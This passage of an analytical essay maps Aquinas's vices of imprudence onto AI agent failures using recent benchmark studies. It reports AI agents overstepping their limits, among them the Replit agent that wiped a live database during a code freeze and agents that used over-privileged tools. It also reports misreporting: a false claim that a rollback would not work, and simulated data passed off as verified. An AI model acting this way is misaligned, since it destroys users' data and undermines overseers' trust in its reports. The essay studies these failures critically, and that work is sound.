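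Other results from the benchmark suggest that command, the step of acting on a settled judgment, was working well. When a written rule said which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested were 97.3% to 100% accurate, and all of their errors were unnecessary questions. When an agent asked a simple permission question and received a plain "yes", it went on to act in 117 of 120 runs. In a related study, no model took the action in any of the 268 runs where the user had said no.

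Lin and colleagues' results point the same way. On 100 of their single-action cases, three set-ups judged a proposed action correctly 95% to 99% of the time when they received all the evidence. They completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases when they had to gather the evidence, construct the action and submit it themselves. In a separate comparison, the researchers supplied the proposed action in both conditions, so the agent only had to find the evidence and give a verdict. The gap was between 5 and 13 points in six of the eight set-ups with usable results, and in one set-up it reversed. Because the two comparisons use different measures, the difference between them only suggests that agents perform much worse when they have to work out the candidate action themselves.

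The whole gap may not be precipitation. Flash-Lite, which had the largest fall, also most often declined to act where the students would have acted, so some of the questions it stopped asking may have been unnecessary. Its judgments shifted by up to 23.8 points depending on the format of the question, so 47.5% isn't a stable baseline for measuring its behaviour. Pochampally concludes that we can't tell from the data which difference between the two settings caused the drop.

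On this evidence, precipitation is the better provisional description, but an agent's trajectory could show otherwise in a particular case. If the agent's reasoning text concludes that it should ask the user, and its next step is to delete the file, it has failed in command. An experiment could test for this by having the agent give its verdict and then carry out the task in the same context. If it still went ahead after deciding to ask, the fault would lie in command. If the gap mostly disappeared, that would suggest the agent had not been raising the question.

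### Delay without deliberation

Making an agent act later may not cure precipitation. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why. It used 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark, each of which gives the agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are standard tools, and three are "risk tools" with far more authority than the task needs. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can go through the normal human-resources system or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool succeeds, so the agent never needs a risk tool.

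The researchers ran eight models with different additions to the prompt. One was an instruction to use the least powerful sufficient tool and, after a failure, to retry it or try others at the same level before using a more powerful one. Another labeled each tool with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models. The late-use figures are the difference between two rates that Parkinson and colleagues report. The remaining runs in each row ended without completing the task.

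| Addition to the prompt | Used a risk tool before trying every standard tool | Used a risk tool only after trying every standard tool | Completed the task without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the early use of risk tools, the benchmark's main measure of failure. But most of the runs that no longer failed this way moved into the next column, and the share of tasks the agent completed safely barely changed. Three other models showed a similar pattern. For Kimi K2.5, however, the labels raised safe completions from 5.5% to 14.2%.

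In one scenario, the Qwen agent had to publish an article. Without the labels or the instruction, it tried one standard tool, received the temporary error and turned to a risk tool. With the labels, it tried each of the three standard tools once, received a temporary error each time and then turned to the same risk tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the call succeeded.

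In the labelled run, the agent took longer to reach the same unnecessary action. It had more information by then, but made no better use of it. Counsel, for Aquinas, is an inquiry that moves from some things to others. Here the agent was told that the fault was temporary, but did not draw the obvious conclusion that the same tool might soon work. Counting the steps or seconds before the risky action would therefore show an improvement in counsel where there was none. The success of the instruction does not prove that the agent deliberated better either, because the instruction supplied the conclusion that the agent had failed to reach. At most, the agent showed some docility in following good advice.

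The experiment also shows that errors tend to set off the rush. When the researchers repeated the scenarios without any errors on two smaller Qwen models, the agents used a risk tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of them. With the errors, early use alone occurred in 56.6% and 63.4%. The PocketOS agent likewise deleted the volume after running into a credentials problem. An obstacle in the middle of a task may be an agent's closest equivalent to Aquinas's impulse, though only in the sense that hasty action tends to follow it.

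A developer can also try to impose counsel from outside the agent. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a separate controller that decides, turn by turn, whether an agent should ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. To train it, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and played out each permitted choice to see how it ended. The controller can therefore learn when inquiry helps more than it hinders, whereas a fixed requirement to wait would apply either way. The gains were small, at most 0.0575 in the benchmark's overall score. The controller also needed a limit on its interventions. Of five limiting rules, only one kept a positive effect after the researchers reweighted the results by type of task. Under that rule, the controller handed back control once it had proposed the same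 kind of move three times in a row.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts at the time, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and had panicked instead of thinking. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked.

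If the agent's explanation were true, it would have acted from impulse, one of Aquinas's two causes, because panic is a passion. The broken code freeze suggests the other cause, contempt of a directing rule, which would make the deletion rash in the strict sense. The developer would respond to impulse by looking for whatever alarmed the agent, and to contempt by enforcing the rule in software, where the agent cannot override it.

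But the word "panicked" is little evidence of panic. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the model wrote it after the event. People explaining such accidents often write that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing is likely to do the same whether or not anything like panic took place. In the same conversation, the model also made a confident but false claim about the rollback, even though a claim about a database is much easier to check than one about its own state of mind.

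The sequence of events is better evidence. By its own account, the agent had queried the database, which was one step towards understanding the present situation. The query returned an empty result, which can have many causes, including a faulty query or a connection to the wrong database. Lemkin was available and had told the agent to get his permission before any change, but it ran the command without asking him.

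## Inconsideration: neglecting what a right judgment depends on

The Replit agent may have erred less in its inquiry than in the conclusion it drew from the empty result. Aquinas discusses bad judgment as "inconsideration" in question 53, article 4. Someone can be guilty of inconsideration even after a long and careful inquiry, although the 1920 translation on New Advent calls it "thoughtlessness", which may suggest that the person didn't think at all.

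Aquinas assigns inquiry to reason and judgment to intellect. His example of judgment comes from demonstrative science. A geometer, for instance, judges whether a result is true by tracing it back to first principles that need no proof. Considering whether something is true therefore belongs chiefly to judgment. A person has the vice of inconsideration when he judges wrongly through "contempt or neglect" of the things on which a right judgment depends.

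The purpose of an action and the facts of the case are probably the nearest thing practical decisions have to the axioms of geometry. A judgment about which laptop to buy should therefore follow from what the buyer asked for and what each laptop costs. Aquinas adds that action requires us to consider more things than theory does, because actions concern particulars. Whether to sell a house today, for example, depends on the tenants, the mortgage and the market.

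Article 2 puts lack of circumspection and lack of caution under inconsideration. Suppose a man books a cheap flight to a wedding. He lacks circumspection if he forgets that the airport is three hours from the church, and he lacks caution if the low fare keeps him from noticing a large baggage fee. In both cases, he neglects something that would have changed his judgment.

### The border with precipitation

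An objector in article 4 argues that precipitation is a kind of inconsideration, since taking counsel involves thinking about many things and a hasty person doesn't think about them. Aquinas doesn't deny that a hasty person thinks too little, but he replies that all the thinking in counsel aims at a right judgment and is complete only when it reaches one. Inconsideration is therefore opposed above all to right judgment.

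For an agent, this suggests checking whether the decisive fact was in its context when it decided. Its counsel failed if it never looked for the fact, and its judgment failed if it had the fact but decided as though it didn't. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests a similar distinction. It removes certain facts from the ordinary tool responses and, in one condition, offers another tool that returns all of them. The agent's trajectory then shows whether it failed to seek the evidence or obtained it and still acted unsafely.

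Besides withholding records, Lin and colleagues altered a record in 22 cases so that it contradicted a condition for acting. This made agents 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points less likely to act, a larger drop than when the record was missing. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different cases, but it suggests that agents respond better to a fact that counts against an action than to the absence of a fact they need.

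### Finding the best product and rejecting it

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that shop online, where a good judgment depends on many small facts. Its nine simulated marketplaces offer things like groceries, lodging and second-hand goods. Each request states hard requirements, such as a maximum price, and preferences, such as the lightest weight. Exactly one product in the catalogue meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so a program can check the purchase.

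Each task has two versions with the same catalogue and prices. In the control version, the marketplace favours no product. In the steered version, it uses eight common sales practices, including sponsored placement, discount badges and delayed prices, to promote a random set of products that never includes the best one. In both versions, every relevant fact is accurate and available before purchase.

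Five models attempted 52 tasks three times in each version, control and steered. They bought the best product in 78.6% of control episodes but only 17.3% of steered ones. They bought a promoted product in 62.8% of steered episodes, compared with 1.3% when the same products weren't promoted.

Much of this damage happened before the agents had properly compared the products. In catalogues of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort never bought the best product in 50 steered episodes, and each time it stopped on the first of 88 result pages, which is a failure of counsel. But placement also affected how agents judged the products they saw. Agents visited one inferior product in 45 of 60 episodes when it was in its ordinary position, but never bought it. When the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot, agents visited it in all 60 episodes and bought it 48 times.

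Another experiment is close to Aquinas's idea of tracing a judgment back to its principles. The researchers reversed the order of two equally important preferences in the request, such as light weight and long battery life for a laptop. GPT-5.6 Sol bought whichever inspected product was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 episodes with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The agent had the request throughout but judged the products by a different standard, giving the first-mentioned preference a priority in its stated reasons that the user had never given it.

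The clearest cases of inconsideration are 23 episodes in which the agent found the best product and then excluded it because the agent had misread, forgotten or misjudged a decisive fact. Most often, it confused the list price with the price the user would have to pay. Li and colleagues don't say in how many failed episodes the agent found the best product, so the 23 cases don't establish how often this failure occurs.

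The researchers turned on delayed pricing alone to test whether a delayed fact could cause similar mistakes. The search results showed the true price of a product's basic version, but only the product page showed the price of the version the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Terra at low reasoning effort made a poor purchase in 35 of 60 episodes, each time buying the product with the delayed price. The larger Sol model, also at low effort, missed the best product in 10 of 60.

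Comparing products by the wrong version's price shows a lack of circumspection, because the basic price is accurate but doesn't apply to this request. Some of Terra's 35 purchases may instead be failures of counsel, if the agent chose the product before looking up the full price. Sales practices that make a product look better than it is would test caution, and they had less effect on Sol at low effort. On their own, discount framing led to 4 failures in 60 episodes, trust badges to 2, and signs of scarcity or popularity to 1.

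### Evidence that agents have but don't use

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) described this kind of failure in earlier models. It examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, and labelled each run by the first step that went wrong. It distinguished failures to gather information from "exploitation failures", in which the agent had the information but used it incorrectly. Exploitation failures made up 75% of GPT-4.1's failures in airline tasks, 88% in retail, 60% in file handling and 33% in managing customer records. In medical-records tasks, by contrast, 91% of its failures came from not finding the necessary data.

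Some exploitation failures are arithmetic mistakes rather than inconsideration, such as when an agent collects every customer-service time correctly but miscalculates the average. The airline failures are better examples of inconsideration. Agents had the rules about changing reservations, but sometimes changed a booking they were not allowed to change or told a customer that a permitted change was forbidden.

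The *CAVEAT* results show that models released in 2026 still make such mistakes. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer geographic requests, describes the same pattern. It distinguishes having information from using it to constrain a decision. In its examples, an agent can repeat a relevant fact and still give an answer that conflicts with it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 68 of the runs analyzed (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the agents' error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued unchanged. In one of these, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

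The 41 runs without any mention look like neglect, although an agent can take account of a fact without writing about it. Acknowledging a fact and carrying on looks more like contempt, but the agent may have failed to see why the fact mattered. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the whole error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

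A misjudgment can also happen before any visible mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looks for the decisive step, at which a coding agent loses its task. In 35 of 47 trajectories, that step came at or before the agent's first edit. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, yet judges who tried to identify them picked edits 31% of the time. The paper suggests that failure depends on the interpretation an agent adopts after reading something. The evidence is indirect, because reads made up 81% of decisive steps but also 75% of all steps.

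### Accepting a partial match

An agent can also consider only some of the requirements and accept the first candidate that meets them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule from nuclear magnetic resonance data, which indicate how many hydrogen atoms of each kind a molecule contains. Its proposed structure should have produced a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 parts per million. The data showed a signal at nearly the same position, 1.43, but from only three hydrogens. The agent noted the discrepancy and kept its answer.

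Users who reveal their requirements gradually may make partial matches more likely. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for user behaviours that made agents fail while leaving the task solvable, then compared 139 pairs of successful and failed runs by GPT-5.4. One recurring weakness was that the agent committed before it had resolved all the relevant options or constraints. When requests arrived bit by bit, its search of the options was often incomplete. These are associations, so the gradual requests may not have caused the failures.

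One possible remedy is to have the agent criticize its plan before executing it. (Skipping a check on finished work is closer to negligence.) In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, compares it with a list of common planning errors and revises the plan if it finds one. If the plan stops working during the task, the agent writes a new one and criticizes that too.

To make the list, the researchers had a language model compare successful and failed attempts at the same questions. The three errors on the list are not verifying every constraint, choosing the wrong tool, and checking content too superficially. In one example of the first error, an agent had to identify an actor and settled on Richard Griffiths without checking that he met every condition in the question.

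Wang and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1, the share of correct answers rose from 46.06% to 58.18%, which is about 20 more of the 165 questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 50.30% to 59.39%. Two methods that review an agent's actions afterward each reached 49.70% with GPT-4.1. The extra criticism raised the cost by about 18%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones might gain less.

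When the researchers removed the list of known errors, GPT-4.1's score fell to 50.30%. Telling the agent to criticize its plan therefore helped much less when it had no specific standards to apply, roughly as we would expect from Aquinas's account of judgment. But removing the agent's ability to replan during the task lowered the score almost as much, to 51.52%, so better judgment before acting doesn't explain the whole gain.

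The system flagged errors in 74.44% of the plans it reviewed, and 64.92% of those errors were failures to verify constraints. These figures are weak evidence of how common partial matches are, because a language model classified the errors into only three categories, and a flagged plan might still have led to the right answer.

### Neglect and inability

Aquinas doesn't blame every bad judgment. In article 1, he distinguishes the absence of prudence, which can be without sin, as in the young, from the lack of prudence that someone "can and ought to have". In article 4, an objector quotes Christ's instruction to his disciples to take no thought about what to say. Aquinas answers that this applies when they have no opportunity to think, because they lack knowledge or face a sudden demand. The instruction doesn't excuse someone who could think and chooses not to.

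We can call an agent's mistake inconsideration only if we have evidence that the agent could have judged correctly, such as success on another attempt. The 23 *CAVEAT* episodes came from 19 combinations of model, task and condition. In 13 of those combinations, the same model handled the decisive fact correctly on another attempt and succeeded. A model's output varies between attempts, so one success doesn't prove a reliable ability, but an agent is unlikely to pick the single best product out of about 70 by luck.

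When Song and colleagues gave a model only the data it needed for an operation it had failed, such as a list of times to average, it consistently got the answer right. They concluded that irrelevant material in the context had distracted the agent. The result shows that the model could calculate an average, but not that it could pick out the relevant numbers from a long context, and picking out what matters is a large part of judgment.

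Aquinas might not accept distraction as an excuse. In article 6 he says that imprudence arises chiefly from lust, because sexual pleasure absorbs the mind and corrupts its judgment. But a person usually has some control over what distracts him, whereas an agent's harness and tools largely determine what goes into its context. Song and colleagues reduced the burden on agents by having tools sort results and report whether the rules allowed a change. Together with other changes to the agents' environment, this raised average success rates by 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the type of task.

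More reasoning can also show that an agent had an ability it wasn't using. In the steered version of *CAVEAT*'s general store, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. But a developer or user normally chooses the effort setting, so if the agent thought too little, the neglect may be theirs rather than the agent's.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use complete solutions placed in their surroundings, either as a file or as a documented command. In 97.54% of runs on a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.53%. The model could easily have called it. It might have avoided the solution because using it seemed like cheating, which would be a judgment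 rather than neglect.

On a benchmark of command-line tasks, however, when the same model had seen a solution, it used it 17.65% of the time at low reasoning effort and 45.69% at high effort. If it had been avoiding the solutions on principle, we might expect more reasoning to make it use them less. On the everyday tasks, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the shopping failures with a harness that has the agent write down the user's requirements and stated priorities before it browses. The harness also provides a tool for checking, before purchase, whether any unresolved fact could change the decision. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate in the steered store from 11.7% to 66.7%. Written advice to follow a similar procedure raised it only to 30.0%.

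Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, rose from 0.0% to 4.2% with the same harness on a slightly smaller set of tasks. It reached 22.9% only after further training on the procedure. Terra seems to have had an ability that it often didn't use, while Qwen probably lacked it. If both models bought the same wrong laptop after similar trajectories, Terra's mistake could still be inconsideration and Qwen's could be inability.

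## Inconstancy: dropping a good plan

Someone who inquires carefully and judges rightly can still abandon a good purpose before achieving it. Aquinas calls this vice inconstancy and discusses it in question 53, article 5. Suppose a student rightly decides to spend the evening revising for an exam. A friend then invites her to a party, and she goes because it appeals to her more, although she hasn't learned anything that makes revising a worse idea.

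Aquinas thinks this kind of withdrawal begins in appetite. In New Advent's text, a man leaves an earlier good purpose only because of "something being inordinately pleasing to him". But the withdrawal is complete only when his reason is deceived and rejects what it had rightly accepted. Reason can resist the passions, so if it gives way, it does so through its own weakness. Aquinas therefore counts inconstancy as a kind of imprudence and not only as a disorder of desire.

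In article 5, Aquinas answers objections to placing inconstancy under imprudence. One is that inconstancy must be opposed to fortitude, because perseverance in difficult matters belongs to fortitude. Aquinas replies that perseverance belongs to all the moral virtues, since they all share in the good of prudence, but chiefly to fortitude, because it faces the strongest contrary impulse. Another objection quotes the Letter of James, which connects inconstancy with envy and contention. Aquinas grants that envy and anger cause inconstancy, but only by acting on the appetite, where inconstancy begins. In article 6, he adds that they draw reason away to something else, whereas lust destroys reason's judgment entirely.

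The remaining objection is that a person who doesn't persevere is merely incontinent if he gives way to pleasure, or soft if he gives way to discomfort. Aquinas answers that continence and perseverance seem to belong to reason. The continent person has bad desires and the persevering person suffers great sorrow, but in both, reason stands firm. He therefore treats both as kinds of constancy. A student who badly wants to go to a party but keeps revising is constant.

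Aquinas calls inconstancy a failure of command because the first judgment was right and nothing has refuted it. Inconstancy is still hard to distinguish from inconsideration, the failure of judgment, because rejecting a sound purpose can look like making a new and worse judgment. An agent that abandons a sound repair because it misread a test result has judged badly, while one that abandons the repair with no new evidence is closer to inconstancy.

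### Measuring whether agents keep to a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely programming agents follow a plan in their standing instructions. They used SWE-agent, a harness in which a model tries to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Its standard plan, which the harness doesn't enforce, has four phases: the agent finds and reads the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), edits the code (patch) and tests the result (validation).

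The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small in eight settings. One used the standard plan and another used no plan. Two removed a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added one (running the project's existing tests or summarising the changes). Another put the patch before reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps. Most of the study's 21,120 trajectories (16,991 in an earlier version) come from running every model in every setting on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs.

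To score a trajectory, a program labels each step with its phase and calculates three fractions. Plan compliance, or PC, is the cube root of their product. The table shows the calculation for two of the paper's examples. In the first, the agent covers every phase but starts reproducing the bug before exploring the code. In the second, it navigates, patches and submits.

| Measure | How to calculate it | All phases, wrong order | Navigation and patch only |
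|---|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance (PPC) | Planned phases that appear, divided by all planned phases | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Order compliance (POC) | Largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by all planned phases | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Phase fidelity (PPF) | Planned phases, divided by planned phases plus any other kinds of step | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Plan compliance (PC) | ∛(PPC × POC × PPF) | 0.91 | 0.63 |

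The paper doesn't work out the order score for the second example. The table's denominator includes the two absent phases, as the formula implies. Leaving them out would raise PC to 0.79. Neither agent fixed its bug, so an agent can score 0.91 and still fail.

The next table gives the results under the standard plan. Each pair shows average PC in runs that fixed the bug and in runs that did not.

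| Model | Tasks solved | PC, all tasks (solved / unsolved) | PC, easy tasks | PC, medium tasks | PC, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.64 |

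Devstral-small followed the plan most closely and solved the most tasks, but the pattern doesn't hold across the other models. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely than GPT-5 mini but solved far fewer tasks. In three of the four models, solved runs followed the plan more closely than unsolved ones, though the difference is statistically clear only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. Even for these two, failure may have caused some of the low compliance, since an agent that breaks down before it writes a patch never reaches validation.

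GPT-5 mini's successful runs followed the plan less closely than its failed runs on easy and medium tasks, but much more closely on hard ones. Liu and colleagues explain that the model tends to skip reproducing easier bugs, because the bug report often contains everything the agent needs to find the fault. If so, many of its departures from the plan were sensible.

### Good departures and bad plans

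Aquinas's definition requires the purpose to be good, and PC doesn't measure whether it is. PC compares a trajectory with a plan, so it rises when an agent follows a bad plan faithfully and falls when an agent improves on a mediocre one. For example, Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests as well as writing new ones. The standard plan doesn't include running existing tests, so doing so counts as a fifth kind of step and lowers phase fidelity to 4/5. Liu and colleagues consider the practice useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

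Sometimes the plan prevented a solution. To allow for chance variation, the researchers looked only at tasks where a model's result under the standard plan was the same every time. Each model solved between 4 and 16 of these tasks only without the plan. Agents following the plan wrote faulty reproduction tests and repeatedly tried to make patches pass them, while agents without it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. An agent that left the plan at that point would have been less compliant but fixed the bug. However, these successes may be less impressive than they look, because the models might have seen the solutions in training.

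Removing the plan altogether reduced every model's success rate, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and more for the DeepSeek models. But a poor plan tended to do more harm than no plan. When the plan left out only reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan at all, and they solved notably fewer tasks. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed their habit of reproducing bugs. Leaving out validation greatly hurt GPT-5 mini, which otherwise used that phase to catch and correct faulty patches.

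DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most under the altered plans, but its results are weak evidence about planning. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 runs, so the harness couldn't execute them. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the only change was a request for a summary at the end.

Extra steps in a plan could also hurt. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan began with running the existing tests, probably because their long output led the agent to start fixing the test environment. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. That lowered its order score, although confirming a bug before trying to fix it is usually a good idea.

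In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use one language-model judge to score the quality of an agent's plan and another to score whether the agent's actions follow it. An agent can therefore score high on adherence and low on plan quality. The plan-quality judge was the least consistent of all their judges from one run to the next, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.628, though rewriting its instructions raised this to 0.814.

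### Whether the agent accepted the plan

The inconstant person rejects something that his own reason had accepted. SWE-agent's plan, by contrast, comes from the harness's developers, who give it to the model in a prompt. A nurse who never intends to use the checklist her hospital gives her may be disobedient when she skips a step, but she isn't inconstant.

The runs without a plan suggest that some of the agents were in a similar position. In those runs, the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to patching. With the standard plan in the prompt, they still often skipped reproduction. They may never have adopted that part of the plan, in which case they had no purpose to abandon. But the plan had some influence on them, since both models did much worse without it.

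Acceptance is easier to establish when an agent has agreed on a plan with its user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about delegating work to agents, places 763 reports, or 11.5% of the total, in a category for departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the agent had announced or settled with the user. Only 35 reports concern agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures count complaints rather than measure failure rates, and a user who has just approved a plan is well placed to notice when the agent departs from it.

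Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that models wrote themselves. The model first chose a way of planning and wrote out the steps. The harness then put the plan in the context and ran the same model in an ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

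On three of the four benchmarks, which cover household tasks in a text simulation, web pages and software bugs, agents kept the structure of their own plans in only 12.1% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives this range as 22–45%, which omits the lowest result in its table.) On the fourth, another set of web tasks, they did so in 42.2% to 67.9% of runs.

Agents kept longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8% to 21.4% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan has more steps to miss and one miss is enough to fail the test. The test is also imprecise. Two people judged 100 of the household trajectories, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than the program agreed with either of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and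 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31 to 0.35 across these comparisons.

This is a better test of inconstancy than comparing a model's verdict in one run with its action in another, because here the agent has its own earlier decision in its context. We still can't say that it accepted the plan in the way a person accepts a purpose. A model asked for a plan will write one, but the steps may have little effect on what it does next. At most, we can look for a working form of acceptance, as when an agent announces a plan, follows it for several steps and then stops.

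### Dropping a plan and revising it

If the student's friend had told her that the exam was postponed by a month, she could have gone to the party without being inconstant. She would have had a new fact relevant to her decision, and she would still have intended to do well in the exam. Revising a plan means returning to counsel and judgment because something relevant has changed, whereas dropping it means abandoning it without such a reason.

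A revision in a trajectory should therefore have a trigger, such as an unexpected error, and a new plan that deals with it. In Jia and colleagues' scoring, a quality judge checks whether the new plan sufficiently addresses whatever prompted the change, and an adherence judge then compares the agent's actions with the revised steps. An agent loses no marks for announcing a sensible change of plan, but it loses marks for adherence if it departs from its plan without saying so.

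An agent's reasoning text can't settle whether it dropped a plan for good reason or out of inconstancy, whether or not it states a reason, because that text is an unreliable record of what led to the action. A reader has to check whether the context contains a new fact that really counts against the old plan.

Oota and colleagues found that letting an agent revise its plan sometimes works better than holding it to the original. They compared a harness that makes the agent follow its original plan to the end with one that lets it revise the remaining steps after each result. In the household tasks, revision worked better with all three models. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, solved 66.2% of tasks with revision and 55.0% without. On software bugs, the fixed plan worked better with two of the three models. Ratings of plan quality barely predicted success in the household tasks, so an agent may still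 need to change a plan that looks good.

The paper's largest gain does not show that constancy helps, because the agent also had several attempts at every task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48.0% of the household tasks when it had a plan in its context but nothing to enforce it, and 91.8% with a harness that enforced a form of planning. That harness generated several plans, ran each of them and picked the best outcome. Three attempts with a different planning harness did at least as well.

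### What draws an agent away

Aquinas holds that a person withdraws from a good purpose only when something attracts him. For an AI agent, the obvious candidates are the length of its context and the habits and rewards it got from training.

A long context is more like a distraction from the plan than a rival to it. As an agent works, error messages and file contents pile up between the plan and the latest step, and the plan may have less influence on what the model writes next. Liu and colleagues tested this by reinserting the standard plan every five steps. The reminders reduced departures from the plan and raised success rates, including on the tasks where chance variation was small. This suggests that the agents often hadn't found anything they preferred to the plan. Forgetting a plan, with no competing pull, is closer to what Aquinas means by negligence than to what he means by inconstancy.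 But repeating an instruction also emphasizes it, so the reminders may have worked partly by strengthening the plan against some rival.

Trained habits are a better match for appetite, because they pull an agent toward particular actions regardless of its plan. When Devstral-small reproduces a bug first despite an instruction to patch first, it most likely learned this order in training. Training probably also explains the DeepSeek models' tendency to patch without reproducing the bug. A habit can pull an agent away from a bad plan as well as a good one, so the pull is not always "inordinate" in Aquinas's sense.

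The case for short-term reward as a cause is weaker. A model rewarded for quick results during reinforcement learning might learn to take shortcuts. But Liu and colleagues only speculate that this explains DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls, which look more like malfunctions than like giving in to temptation. The model also receives no reward while it works on a user's task, so reward could affect it then only through habits learned in training.

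An agent's own subgoals can also compete with its purpose. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. For instance, an agent whose job is to verify answers may reject ones that already meet the user's needs because it gives too much weight to its own aim of admitting nothing doubtful. This fits Aquinas's remark that prudence prefers the greater good to the lesser, since checking an answer is good only as a means to giving the user a correct one.

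In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a simulated stock portfolio to manage with a single goal, such as maximising profit. They then sent it stakeholder emails and news stories that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never instructed it to switch. All four models drifted to some extent. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it plainly, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). Stating more forcefully that profit was the only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

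Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the context became longer. But length alone wasn't enough to cause drift, since the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a more explicit prompt. Apart from GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, the models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

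The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the right goal.

The models that named the right goal and didn't pursue it come close to failing in command. But they were continuing a lapse already present in their context, so they didn't withdraw from a purpose they had been following. That earlier pattern was enough to produce the behavior, and nothing suggests that the competing goal attracted them. Some of the apparent drift was also a misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini had trouble keeping fully to the goal until the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks the agent already held,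 had to serve it.

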